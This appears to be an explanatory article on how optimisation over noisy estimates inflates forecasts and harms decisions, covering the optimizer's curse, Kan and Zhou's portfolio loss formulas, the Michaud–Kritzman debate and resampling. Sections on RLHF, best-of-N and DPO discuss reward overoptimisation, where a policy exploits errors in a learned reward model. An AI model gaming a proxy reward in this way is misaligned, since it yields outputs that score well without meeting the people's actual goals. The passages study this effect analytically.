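# Estimation error amplification: from mean-variance portfolio optimisation to AI systems trained on learned rewards

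## What it means to optimise over noisy estimates

Estimation error is the difference between an estimate and the true value that results from limited or noisy data. It causes particular trouble when someone estimates the value of many options and picks the highest, because an option can rank first by being good or by being overestimated. The best-known warning about this comes from finance, where mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, is the standard mathematical method for dividing money among investments. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the method's major problem is a tendency to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than investing equally in every asset.

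Michaud credited optimisation with using information efficiently and with fitting a client's objectives and constraints together. He recommended adjusting the inputs and adding sensible constraints rather than abandoning the method. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) lists his warning among the settled findings of the field.

Developers of language models now follow a similar procedure. They fit a model that predicts how much people will like a response, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. The predicted score is a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. If portfolio optimisation favours assets whose estimates are too favourable, training on a proxy reward may favour responses whose predicted scores are too high. This is an inference from the similarity between the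 two procedures, and it needs separate evidence.

### Forecast, then optimise

An investor who uses mean-variance optimisation usually works in two steps: estimate the inputs from past returns, then choose the best portfolio as if the estimates were true. Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, call this the plug-in rule. More generally, it is a forecast-then-optimise pipeline. The quantity to maximise is

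U(w) = w'µ − (γ/2) w'Σw

Here w is the list of portfolio weights, meaning the share of the investor's money in each risky asset. Whatever remains goes into a riskless asset. The list µ holds each risky asset's expected return in excess of the riskless rate, so w'µ (each weight times its expected return, added up) is the expected excess return of the portfolio. The table Σ, called the covariance matrix, records how much each asset's return varies and how closely the assets move together, and w'Σw is the variance of the portfolio's return. The number γ is the investor's aversion to risk. With two assets the formula becomes

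U = w₁µ₁ + w₂µ₂ − (γ/2)(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two returns and ρ is their correlation. If the investor knew µ and Σ, the best weights would be w* = Σ⁻¹µ/γ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that both assets have a true expected excess return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, that their correlation is 0.8, and that γ is 3. The best portfolio puts about 28% in each asset and has a U of 1.67%, which is equivalent to a guaranteed extra return of that size. If the investor has Σ right but estimates the two returns at 7% and 5%, each off by one percentage point, the formula gives a weight of 69% to the first asset and −14% to the second. A negative weight means that the investor borrows the asset and sells it. Because the two assets move closely together, buying one and selling the other looks like a fairly safe way to collect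 the two-point gap between their estimated returns, but that gap is entirely due to estimation error.

The investor expects a U of 2.08% from this portfolio but gets 1.25%. The first figure is the in-sample value, calculated from the same estimates the investor used to choose the portfolio. The second is the out-of-sample value, calculated from the true parameters.

### The optimizer's curse

The mechanism is easier to see with a short list of options than with continuous weights. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The optimizer's curse* and gave a simple example. Three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst's estimates of their values are independent, normally distributed and unbiased (correct on average), with a standard deviation of one. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is still worth zero, so the decision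 maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from the original article showing that it is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. For N options of this kind, it never exceeds √(2 log N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to language models.

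Choosing the option with the highest estimate gives a biased result even when each estimate is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if, for an option fixed in advance, the errors average to zero over all the estimates the analyst might have produced. But the decision maker chooses after seeing the estimates, and an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive, so the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation that the estimates are unbiased given the true values, but at the moment of decision one knows the estimates and not the true values.

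Selection can bias an estimate even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a language-model system that proposes changes to itself and keeps those that measure well. If a harmful change has a true effect of −e, and the test's noise averages zero with standard deviation e, the measurement is unbiased over all tests. But among the tests where the change measures above zero and so passes, the average error is about 1.53e.

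The general proof takes one line. Write V for an estimate and m for a true value, let i be the chosen option and let j be the option that is truly best. Then

Vᵢ − mᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − mⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − mⱼ

The first inequality holds because j is at least as good as i, and the second because i had the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because j does not depend on the estimates. The first term, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. The errors do not need to be normal or independent for this argument to hold.

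The size of the disappointment depends on such details. It shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. The 2006 article overstated how fast it shrinks because of a simulation error. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, instead of the 0.22 originally printed. At three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07.

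Errors that the options share also reduce the average overestimate of the chosen option. Smith and Winkler give the case of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average.

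Auctions produce a closely related effect, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

### Inflated forecasts, lost performance and unstable decisions

People use "error maximisation" and "the optimizer's curse" for several effects that can occur separately. The general term "error amplification" covers an inflated forecast of the result, a loss of true performance, and decisions that change greatly when the data change slightly.

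Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse is an inflated forecast. Gelman (2026), in a post titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that it does not require a bad choice. When three options are all worth zero, no choice is wrong, so the disappointment of 0.85 involves no loss. Forecasts can also understate risk. *The Dispersion Bias* (2017) analyses portfolios built to have the lowest possible variance, with covariances estimated by a common statistical method. As the number of assets grows, the forecast risk becomes negligible relative to the true risk.

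Performance suffers when the errors change which option wins. In the corrected example with true values one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Each mistake loses at least one standard deviation, so the average loss is at least 0.27, compared with an average disappointment of 0.54. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, calls this loss regret and shows that the best statistical correction depends on whether the aim is to reduce regret or to report the winner's value accurately. For instance, subtracting 0.85 from the winning estimate in the three-option example corrects the forecast but does not change the choice. The literature uses "optimizer's curse" loosely. *Data-Driven Contextual Optimization with Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) applies it to small prediction errors that lead to much worse decisions, which is a loss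 of performance.

Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, separates two effects of estimation error, the inflated forecast and the lost performance. An efficient frontier is the set of portfolios that give the highest expected return for each level of risk. Broadie computes a true frontier from the true inputs, an estimated frontier from the estimates, and an actual frontier, which shows how the portfolios on the estimated frontier would perform under the true inputs. The gap between the estimated and actual frontiers is the amount by which the forecast is inflated, and the gap between the actual and true frontiers is the lost performance.

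In one simulation, an investor has 24 months of data on five securities and chooses the one with the highest estimated return, 4.2% a month. Its true return is 1.4%, while the best of the five has a true return of 2.2%. The estimate is therefore 2.8 percentage points too high, and the investor's true return is 0.8 points lower than the best available.

Researchers dispute how much performance investors lose in practice. In 2006 Mark Kritzman called Michaud's charge hype and offered two examples in defence of optimisation. In a comment on that article, Michaud (2019) treated the examples' inputs as the truth and simulated investors who had to estimate them from 60 months of returns. In the example with eight similar country indices, at moderate risk aversion, the best possible portfolio had a utility of 3.3, equal weighting had 3.0, and the optimised portfolios averaged 1.3. In the example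 with four very different indices, optimised and equally weighted portfolios performed about the same. Michaud runs a firm that sells an alternative optimiser, so he has an interest in the answer, but the contrast between the examples makes sense, because when options are nearly alike, the estimated differences between them are mostly error.

Instability is variation in the decision itself. A decision based on estimates is a random variable, as Chalfant, Collender and Subramanian point out in a paper on mean-variance analysis, and it can vary widely around the true optimum. In the two-asset illustration above, swapping the two estimates would change the weights from 69% and −14% to −14% and 69%. Instability does not necessarily reduce performance much. Broadie found that when the investor's preferences run almost parallel to the frontier, a small change in the inputs can move the optimum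 a long way along it, to a portfolio that is different but still nearly efficient. The investor still pays trading costs if each new batch of data prompts another round of trading.

### Training a model on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to make a language model's responses more useful and less harmful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in statistical terms. It starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses. For each prompt, people see two candidate responses and say which they prefer, because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually another language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that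 the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A's reward is one unit higher than response B's, people are expected to prefer A about 73% of the time. The fitted reward is estimated from a limited number of noisy, subjective comparisons, so it contains estimation error. It may also contain misspecification error, which more data would not remove, for example if the people who compare responses consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones.

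In the second stage an algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that it produces responses with higher predicted reward. If nothing restrains it, the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

average predicted reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before reward training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, measured in nats. If the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

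Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward after the true reward has started to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a toy model small enough to compute exactly. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimisation pressure increases, then falls to 0.40. With a second proxy that overrates an already common output, the true reward falls from the start. The errors are built into the toy model, so it illustrates misspecification, and a noisy reward model need not follow the same curve.

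Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without any further training. The system draws N responses from the language model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. This closely resembles Smith and Winkler's example, and *Decision System Engineering* classes both as taking the maximum of noisy scores. If the N responses were all equally good and the reward model's errors were independent and normal, the winning score would be inflated by the same 0.85 standard deviations for three responses and 1.54 for ten. Real responses differ in quality, so a larger N finds better responses as well as larger overestimates.

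Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales. The reward therefore equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of this policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put τ times this log ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward and fit the policy directly to people's choices. The fitted policy still implies a reward, and DPO still assumes that a single number can express how good a response is.

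### Three meanings of "end-to-end"

If the trouble comes from forecasting first and optimising second, an obvious response is to merge the steps. People call several quite different ways of doing this "end-to-end". Contextual optimisation means choosing decisions using the data available at the time. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana et al., 2023) divides the methods for it into sequential learning and optimisation (forecast-then-optimise), integrated learning and optimisation, and decision rules.

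In the integrated approach, an optimiser still acts on a forecaster's predictions, but the forecaster learns from the quality of the resulting decisions. Training therefore penalises a forecast error heavily if it would ruin the portfolio and not at all if it would leave the decision unchanged.

A learned decision rule goes directly from the available data to a decision without making a forecast, for example by setting each portfolio weight to a weighted sum of a few market indicators. *Achieving Robust Data-driven Contextual Decision Making in a Data Augmentation Way* (2024) cites work by Bazier-Matte and Delage on portfolio rules of this kind. This approach still involves selection over noisy estimates, because someone has to pick the rule, normally the one that did best on past data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that the in-sample result of a decision chosen this way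 is too optimistic on average. It identifies this bias with the optimizer's curse and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

People also apply the label "end-to-end", more loosely, to a policy trained against a fixed learned reward, as in RLHF. The training signal may reach every weight in the language model, but it comes from a reward model that developers fitted and froze beforehand. That reward model is a forecast of what people would prefer, and RLHF optimises the policy as if the forecast were true. In this respect RLHF is closer to the plug-in investor's method than to either kind of end-to-end portfolio method. DPO is closer to a learned decision rule because it fits the policy to the data in one step, but those data record people's comparisons, not the quality of the finished model's responses.

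## Why mean-variance optimisation amplifies errors: the mathematics

How much estimation error harms an optimised portfolio depends mainly on the number of assets and the amount of data on them. Kan and Zhou derived the exact relationship for a plug-in investor with N risky assets and T periods of past returns, assuming that returns are independent across periods and follow a fixed normal distribution.

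### The cost of estimating expected returns

An investor who knows µ and Σ holds w* = Σ⁻¹µ/γ. Putting these weights into the formula for U gives an expected excess return of µ'Σ⁻¹µ/γ and a risk penalty of half that amount, which leaves

U(w*) = θ²/(2γ), where θ² = µ'Σ⁻¹µ

Here θ is the highest Sharpe ratio (expected excess return divided by standard deviation) of any portfolio of risky assets. No portfolio can give this investor a utility above θ²/(2γ).

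Suppose the investor knows Σ but has to estimate µ by averaging the T past returns. The algebra is simplest if the investor regroups the N assets into N uncorrelated portfolios, each with a variance of one. This requires knowing only Σ, and it does not change the range of possible investments. Let mᵢ be the true expected excess return of portfolio i. The squares of the mᵢ add up to θ². The investor's estimate of mᵢ is mᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/T, and the plug-in rule invests (mᵢ + eᵢ)/γ in portfolio i.

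The in-sample utility of that position is (mᵢ + eᵢ)²/(2γ). When we expand the square, 2mᵢeᵢ averages zero but eᵢ² averages 1/T, so the in-sample utility averages (mᵢ² + 1/T)/(2γ).

Out of sample, the position earns mᵢ(mᵢ + eᵢ)/γ, which averages mᵢ²/γ because the error brings no extra return on average. The risk penalty still contains the squared error and averages (mᵢ² + 1/T)/(2γ). Subtracting it leaves (mᵢ² − 1/T)/(2γ). Adding up the N portfolios gives

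average in-sample utility = θ²/(2γ) + N/(2γT)

average out-of-sample utility = θ²/(2γ) − N/(2γT)

The second line is Kan and Zhou's result, and the first follows from the same averages. The forecast is too high by N/(2γT), and the true performance falls short of the best attainable by the same amount. An error in either direction reduces true performance, because overestimating a portfolio's return makes the position too large, while underestimating it makes the position too small or even gives it the wrong sign.

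The loss does not depend on µ or Σ. Each extra asset costs another 1/(2γT), because it adds another mean to estimate, even if it adds nothing to θ². A more risk-averse investor loses less because the positions are smaller. But γ does not affect whether the strategy is worth following at all. An investor who holds no risky assets has a U of zero, so the plug-in investor does worse than that, on average, whenever

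θ² < N/T

Measuring returns more often does not change this comparison. Moving from monthly to daily returns multiplies T by about 21 but divides θ² by about 21, because a day's squared expected return is that much smaller relative to its variance. Kan and Zhou note that when prices move continuously, the estimate of the average return depends only on the first and last observations. Estimates of variances and correlations do improve with more frequent data, so it makes sense to begin with the case where the investor knows Σ.

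### Ten assets and ten years of data

A θ² of 0.04 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 a month, or about 0.7 a year. With this θ² and a γ of 3, an investor who knew the true parameters could attain a utility of 0.04/6, or 0.67% a month. With ten assets and 120 months of returns, the estimation error term for the same γ is 10/(2 × 3 × 120), or 1.39% a month.

The plug-in investor therefore sees an average in-sample utility of 2.06% a month but gets −0.72%, and would be better off leaving everything in the riskless asset. This also follows from the condition above, since θ² (0.04) is less than N/T (0.083). The investor would need 250 months of data, almost 21 years, to break even.

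The sample mean is unbiased, and Kan and Zhou point out that the plug-in weights are the maximum likelihood estimate of the best weights. Statisticians usually consider such estimates very good, and with enough data, no other estimate is more precise. But the investor's utility falls with the square of the error in the weights, and 120 months is too little data to make that square small. Smaller positions would do better on average, though the ideal reduction depends on θ², which the investor also has to estimate.

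### Estimating the covariance matrix as well

In practice the investor must also estimate Σ, so the plug-in weights become Σ̂⁻¹µ̂/γ, where the hats mark estimates. Kan and Zhou show that, on average, these weights are T/(T−N−2) times the best weights. In the ten-asset example the factor is 120/108, so the average position is 11% too large.

Mean-variance optimisation amplifies errors because it inverts the estimated covariance matrix. Suppose an investor with a single risky asset is equally likely to estimate its variance at half or at one and a half times the true value. The estimate is right on average. But the position is inversely proportional to the estimated variance, so it is either twice the correct size or two thirds of it, and averages 1.33 times the correct size. With many assets, the effect is larger because the optimiser can also combine them into portfolios whose estimated risk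 happens to be too low.

Kan and Zhou's formula for the full problem can be arranged as

average out-of-sample utility = k θ²/(2γ) − c N/(2γT)

k = [T/(T−N−2)] × [2 − T(T−2)/((T−N−1)(T−N−4))]

c = T²(T−2)/((T−N−1)(T−N−2)(T−N−4))

If the investor knew Σ, k and c would both equal one. With ten assets and 120 months, k is 0.86 and c is 1.36. The useful part of the utility falls from 0.67% to 0.57% a month, while the loss from errors in the means rises from 1.39% to 1.89%. The average utility is therefore about −1.32%, compared with −0.72% for an investor who knows Σ. The in-sample figure also becomes more overstated, rising from 2.06% to 2.28%, because the same factor of 120/108 applies to it.

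The two kinds of error multiply because the weights are a product of Σ̂⁻¹ and µ̂. A position that exists only because of an error in the estimated means becomes larger when the investor underestimates its risk. A position's variance depends on the square of its size, so when these positions average 11% too large and also vary from sample to sample, the variance they contribute rises by 36%.

Kan and Zhou calculated the loss from each source of error, as a percentage of the attainable utility, when θ is 0.2. The interaction column shows the loss beyond what the two errors would cause separately.

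| Assets | Months | Means only | Covariances only | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 480 | 52% | 3% | 4% | 59% |
| 10 | 120 | 208% | 14% | 75% | 298% |
| 10 | 60 | 417% | 43% | 387% | 847% |
| 25 | 60 | 1,042% | 337% | 5,212% | 6,590% |

A loss above 100% means the investor would do better to hold no risky assets. With plenty of data, errors in the means account for nearly all the loss. This agrees with the common view, supported by Chopra and Ziemba's simulations, that errors in covariances matter little. With 25 assets and 60 months of data, most of the loss comes from the interaction between errors in the means and errors in the covariances, which an analysis that treated Σ as known would leave out.

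When Σ is uncertain, the ten-asset investor needs almost 25 years of data to break even, about four years more than when Σ is known. Investors need more data if the assets' attainable utility is lower. Kan and Zhou also calibrated their formula to ten portfolios of New York Stock Exchange companies grouped by size, for which the attainable utility is 0.42% a month. The plug-in investor's average utility from these portfolios is still slightly negative after 420 months (35 years) of data.

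### Similar assets and extreme positions

So far the formulas describe utility. The weights themselves can be much more erratic, especially when some of the assets are close substitutes. For two assets with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the best weights satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = (µ₁ + µ₂)/(γσ²(1 + ρ))

w₁ − w₂ = (µ₁ − µ₂)/(γσ²(1 − ρ))

The total amount invested depends on the sum of the expected returns, and small errors barely change it. The gap between the two weights depends on the difference in expected returns divided by 1 − ρ, and 1 − ρ is close to zero when the assets move almost together. In the earlier example, with estimates of 7% and 5% and a correlation of 0.8, the weights were 69% and −14%. With a correlation of 0.99, the same estimates would give weights of 858% and −808%.

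*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives a similar example for an investor who invests only in two risky assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the optimiser chooses weights of 635% and −535%.

This portfolio's expected return is 14.4% on the estimated figures, but its true expected return is 8%, the same as any other mix, because both assets return 8% and the weights add up to 100%. Its standard deviation is 26%, compared with 20% for the even split. Although the forecast is badly wrong and the weights are absurd, the true Sharpe ratio falls only from 0.40 to 0.31, before the costs of borrowing and trading.

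Best and Grauer (1991) studied this sensitivity for larger portfolios in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*. When the only constraint is that the weights add up to the investor's budget, small changes in the assets' expected returns can greatly alter the portfolio's weights, expected return and variance. When they also ruled out negative weights, the weights remained extremely sensitive, and a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return pushed half the securities out of the portfolio. But the portfolio's expected return and standard deviation hardly changed.

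Palczewski and Palczewski (2014) explain in *Theoretical and empirical estimates of mean-variance portfolio sensitivity* that the sensitivity in Best and Grauer's formulas depends on the eigenvalues of Σ. These eigenvalues are the variances of a set of uncorrelated combinations of the assets. With two equally risky assets, the first combination holds both and has variance proportional to 1 + ρ. The second buys one asset and sells the other, and has variance proportional to 1 − ρ. Inverting Σ divides by these variances, so for a given estimated return the optimiser puts the most weight on the combination with the lowest estimated variance. The weights become unstable when the eigenvalues are small or when the ratio of the largest to the smallest is large. In the two-asset case, this ratio is 9 at a correlation of 0.8 and 199 at 0.99.

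High correlation does not necessarily increase the loss of utility, however. Kan and Zhou's formula for the loss, N/(2γT), does not contain ρ. When two assets move almost together, an investor can estimate the difference between their average returns quite precisely from historical data, and this offsets the larger bets. Suppose both assets have a standard deviation of 20% a year, γ is 3 and the investor has ten years of data. At a correlation of 0.8, a typical error in the estimated difference is 4 percentage points, which moves the gap between the weights by 167 percentage points. At 0.99, a typical error is only 0.9 percentage points but moves the gap by 745. The resulting loss of utility is 1.67% a year in both cases.

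The offset disappears if the errors do not shrink as the assets become more correlated. An analyst who forecasts each return separately might be wrong by a percentage point about either asset, whatever their correlation. The loss from such errors grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ).

Errors in Σ also contribute to the instability. Palczewski and Palczewski examined eight sets of stock and bond data, with between 5 and 17 assets each. Errors in Σ typically explained 28% of the variability of the weights with monthly data and 14% with weekly data, assuming a Sharpe ratio of 1 for the market portfolio. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, these percentages were about half as large. A good deal of instability would therefore remain even with better estimates of expected returns.

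### When there are almost as many assets as observations

The denominators in Kan and Zhou's formula contain the factor T − N − 4, so the expected loss grows without limit as the number of periods, T, falls towards N + 4. With 20 months of data, the ten-asset investor's average utility would be −147% a month.

Expected returns are not needed for this to happen. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2007), in *Divergent estimation error in portfolio optimization and in linear regression*, consider an investor who ignores expected returns and looks only for the portfolio with the lowest variance. They compare the true standard deviation of the portfolio the investor chooses with the lowest possible one. When N and T are both large, the ratio is

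q₀ = 1/√(1 − N/T)

With twelve observations per asset, the chosen portfolio is 4% riskier than the best one. With two, it is 41% riskier. When the number of assets, N, is nine tenths of the number of observations, T, the chosen portfolio is more than three times as risky as the best one, and when N reaches T the ratio of their risks becomes infinite.

Once the number of assets, N, reaches the number of past periods, T, some combination of assets will by chance have had the same return in every period. It looks riskless in the sample, so its estimated risk does not limit the position the optimiser takes. When N is still below T, some combinations look nearly riskless for the same reason, and the optimiser gives them too much weight. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits report that the weights fluctuate strongly even with three or five observations per asset, when the portfolio's risk is only 22% or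 12% above the minimum, respectively.

A ban on short selling (negative weights) stops positions from growing without limit, but it does not make the solution stable. As N approaches T, more weights become zero, and a new sample gives a different set of zeros. The assets that remain in the portfolio are then a poor guide to which assets are worth holding.

The result depends on the ratio N/T, so a bigger dataset does not help if the investor uses it to consider proportionally more assets. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* similarly shows that the usual estimated strategies fall short of the best attainable Sharpe ratio when the number of assets is high relative to the sample. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits show that the problem has the same mathematical structure in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of variables to data, with extra prediction error taking the place of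 extra risk. This is one reason to ask whether reward models with many fitted parameters cause similar trouble, although they are far from linear.

### What fat-tailed returns add

Real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, meaning that extreme months are more common. Kan and Lassance (2024), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Fat Tails and Parameter Uncertainty*, model this by letting all the assets become more or less volatile together. They measure the fatness of the tails with a number κ, which is zero for normal returns. When T is large relative to N, the average loss of utility is approximately

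(N + [(N + 2)(1 + κ) − 1]θ²)/(2γT)

The first part, N/(2γT), is the loss from estimating the means, and fat tails don't change it. The rest comes from estimating Σ, and it grows with κ because a few extreme months can dominate the estimated covariances. In Kan and Lassance's example with five assets, 120 months, a θ of 0.3 and a γ of 1, moving from normal returns to a κ of 2 increases the loss from 2.3% to 2.8% a month. The portfolio's average return also goes up, because the positions are larger, but its variance goes up by more.

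Fat tails increase the loss from errors in the estimated means, especially when there are many assets relative to the amount of data. Kan and Lassance show that, in large samples with a fixed ratio of assets (N) to observations (T), fat tails multiply this loss by a further factor. For a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of fat-tailed returns, the factor rises from one towards two as N approaches T. Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails, and they estimate between about four and eight for the monthly returns in their datasets.

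Palczewski and Palczewski found, by contrast, that departures from normality had very little effect on the stability of the weights. They resampled blocks of actual returns, which preserved the fat tails and the links between successive periods. The results mostly agreed with their formulas for normal returns. The two findings are compatible, because Palczewski and Palczewski used datasets with at most 17 assets, and the approximation above implies a small effect when θ² is small and data are plentiful. With ten assets and a θ² of 0.04, raising κ from zero to 2 increases the approximate loss by only 9%.

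### Kritzman's objection and Michaud's reply

In *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), Michaud describes optimisation as a chaotic system in which small changes to the inputs often lead to large changes in the portfolio, and says the resulting portfolios often have little reliable investment value. Kritzman objected in 2006 that this sensitivity to inputs does not imply that the portfolios lack investment value.

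*Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, which Kritzman later co-wrote, restates the reasoning. It accepts that an optimiser puts too much into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, which makes the portfolio's weights and its forecast return and risk wrong. But it argues that optimisation is reasonably robust in most cases, particularly when choosing among broad asset classes. If assets have similar expected returns and risks, small errors may greatly change the weights, but swapping one asset for a near-substitute hardly changes the outcome. If the assets are very different, small errors do not change the weights much.

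Best and Grauer's results support this argument when the investor cannot sell short. An investor who divides money between two almost identical funds, without borrowing or selling short, will do about equally well with any split. The argument is weaker when short selling is allowed, because the investor can then make a very large bet on a tiny difference between two similar assets.

In the simulation from Michaud's 2019 reply, described earlier, optimised portfolios of the eight similar country indices had lower average utility than equal weighting at all three levels of risk aversion he tried. At the lowest level, the optimised portfolios' utility averaged 3.4, compared with 4.5 for equal weighting, and at the highest the figures were −2.0 and 0.1. The optimised portfolios' Sharpe ratio averaged 0.30, compared with 0.35 for equal weighting and a best possible ratio of 0.37.

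These Sharpe ratios partly support both men. The eight indices are so alike that equal weighting is nearly as good as the best portfolio, and even the optimised portfolios achieve about four fifths of the highest attainable ratio. But because equal weighting leaves so little room for improvement, estimation errors lower the ratio by more than optimisation could have raised it.

Another difference is that Kritzman's argument concerns small errors, while Michaud's simulation uses the errors that five years of data would produce. For an index with a standard deviation of 17% a year, the standard error of the average annual return after five years is 7.6 percentage points, which is larger than most plausible differences in expected return between countries.

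Of the three effects that make up error amplification, Kritzman concedes instability but disputes that it seriously harms performance. Michaud's reply shows a loss of performance in the example with similar assets, and little difference from equal weighting in the other. It does not measure how inflated the optimiser's forecasts were, because the in-sample figures in his table are the best utilities attainable under the true inputs, not the utilities the simulated investors expected. Kan and Zhou's formulas leave little doubt that the forecasts would have been too high, and Kritzman's side does not deny it.

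A simulation with more favourable inputs gave a result closer to Kritzman's position. In a master's thesis, *Is estimation error overhyped?*, Mirpuri (2014) simulated 30 years of daily returns on eight asset classes whose best portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. The optimised portfolios often had very different weights from the best one, yet their true Sharpe ratios averaged around 0.9. The formulas suggest that this result differs from Michaud's because the signal, θ², was much larger than the noise, N/T. Measured in years, θ² was 1 and N/T was 8/30, or 0.27, in Mirpuri's simulation, while in Michaud's θ² was about 0.14 and N/T was 8/5, or 1.6. This comparison is rough, because the formulas assume an investor who can hold cash and sell short without limit.

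*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames the poor record of optimised portfolios on investors who estimate expected returns from short, recent samples, and recommends longer samples. More data would help, but the amount required can be impractical. With eight assets and a maximum annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37, an investor who relied on the sample mean alone would need about 58 years of returns to do better than holding no risky assets, even if expected returns never changed and the investor knew Σ.

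## How resampling, shrinkage and robust optimisation reduce the damage

Investors who cannot wait decades for more data can change how the optimiser uses the data they have. Michaud proposed resampling, which means optimising many times over simulated data and averaging the results. Shrinkage pulls the estimates or the positions towards a cautious default. Robust optimisation chooses the portfolio with the best worst case over a set of plausible inputs. The resulting portfolios look worse on the original estimates than the portfolio from ordinary optimisation, but investors accept this in the hope of losing less to noise.

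### Michaud's resampling algorithm

Michaud and Michaud (2007), in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. Treat the estimated means and covariances as if they were true, simulate a history of returns from them (for example, 120 months), and estimate new means and covariances from that history.
2. Compute the efficient frontier for the new inputs, subject to the investor's constraints, and record a fixed number of portfolios along it, from the least risky to the one with the highest return.
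3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Average the weights of the matching portfolios. The average of all the least risky portfolios becomes the least risky portfolio on the resampled frontier, and so on up to the highest-return portfolios.

Michaud's firm, New Frontier Advisors, sells this alternative optimiser. Richard and Robert Michaud patented the procedure, and the firm holds the exclusive licence.

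Their example uses ten years of monthly returns on 20 large American companies, with no short selling. At the high-return end, the ordinary frontier portfolio holds only Network Appliance, which had an average return of 55% a year and a standard deviation of 79%. The resampled portfolio at that end is well diversified and has a standard deviation of 45%. Portfolios on the upper half of the ordinary frontier hold at most seven of the 20 stocks, while every resampled portfolio holds all of them.

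In the resampled portfolio with the highest return, each asset's weight is the share of simulations in which it has the highest average return. The two assets in the earlier illustration have estimated returns of 7% and 5%, standard deviations of 20% and a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary optimiser puts 100% in the first asset. In simulated ten-year histories, the gap between the two average returns has a mean of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 4, so the first asset has the higher average return in 69% of simulations. The resampled portfolio therefore puts 69% in the first asset and 31% in the second.

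The simulated histories can be shorter or longer than the real one. With one-year histories the same portfolio would be 56% and 44%, with 40-year histories 84% and 16%, and with 1,000-year histories almost 100% and 0%. The number of simulated observations therefore acts as a setting for confidence in the estimates. A large number reproduces the ordinary frontier, and a small number moves every portfolio towards equal or benchmark weights. Michaud and Michaud present this setting as a scale from 1 to 10 and leave the choice to the investor.

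Estimated return always rises with risk along an ordinary efficient frontier, but along a resampled frontier it can peak and then fall. Suppose that the second asset instead has an estimated return of 1%, a standard deviation of 100% and no correlation with the first. It has the higher average return in 43% of ten-year simulations because it is so volatile. The resampled portfolio at the aggressive end therefore holds 43% of it and has an estimated return of 4.4%. The least risky portfolio holds about 4% of it and has an estimated return of 6.8%. Michaud and Michaud call the peak the maximum return point and advise investors not to take more risk than that. They report that such peaks are rare when choosing among asset classes but common with large collections of stocks.

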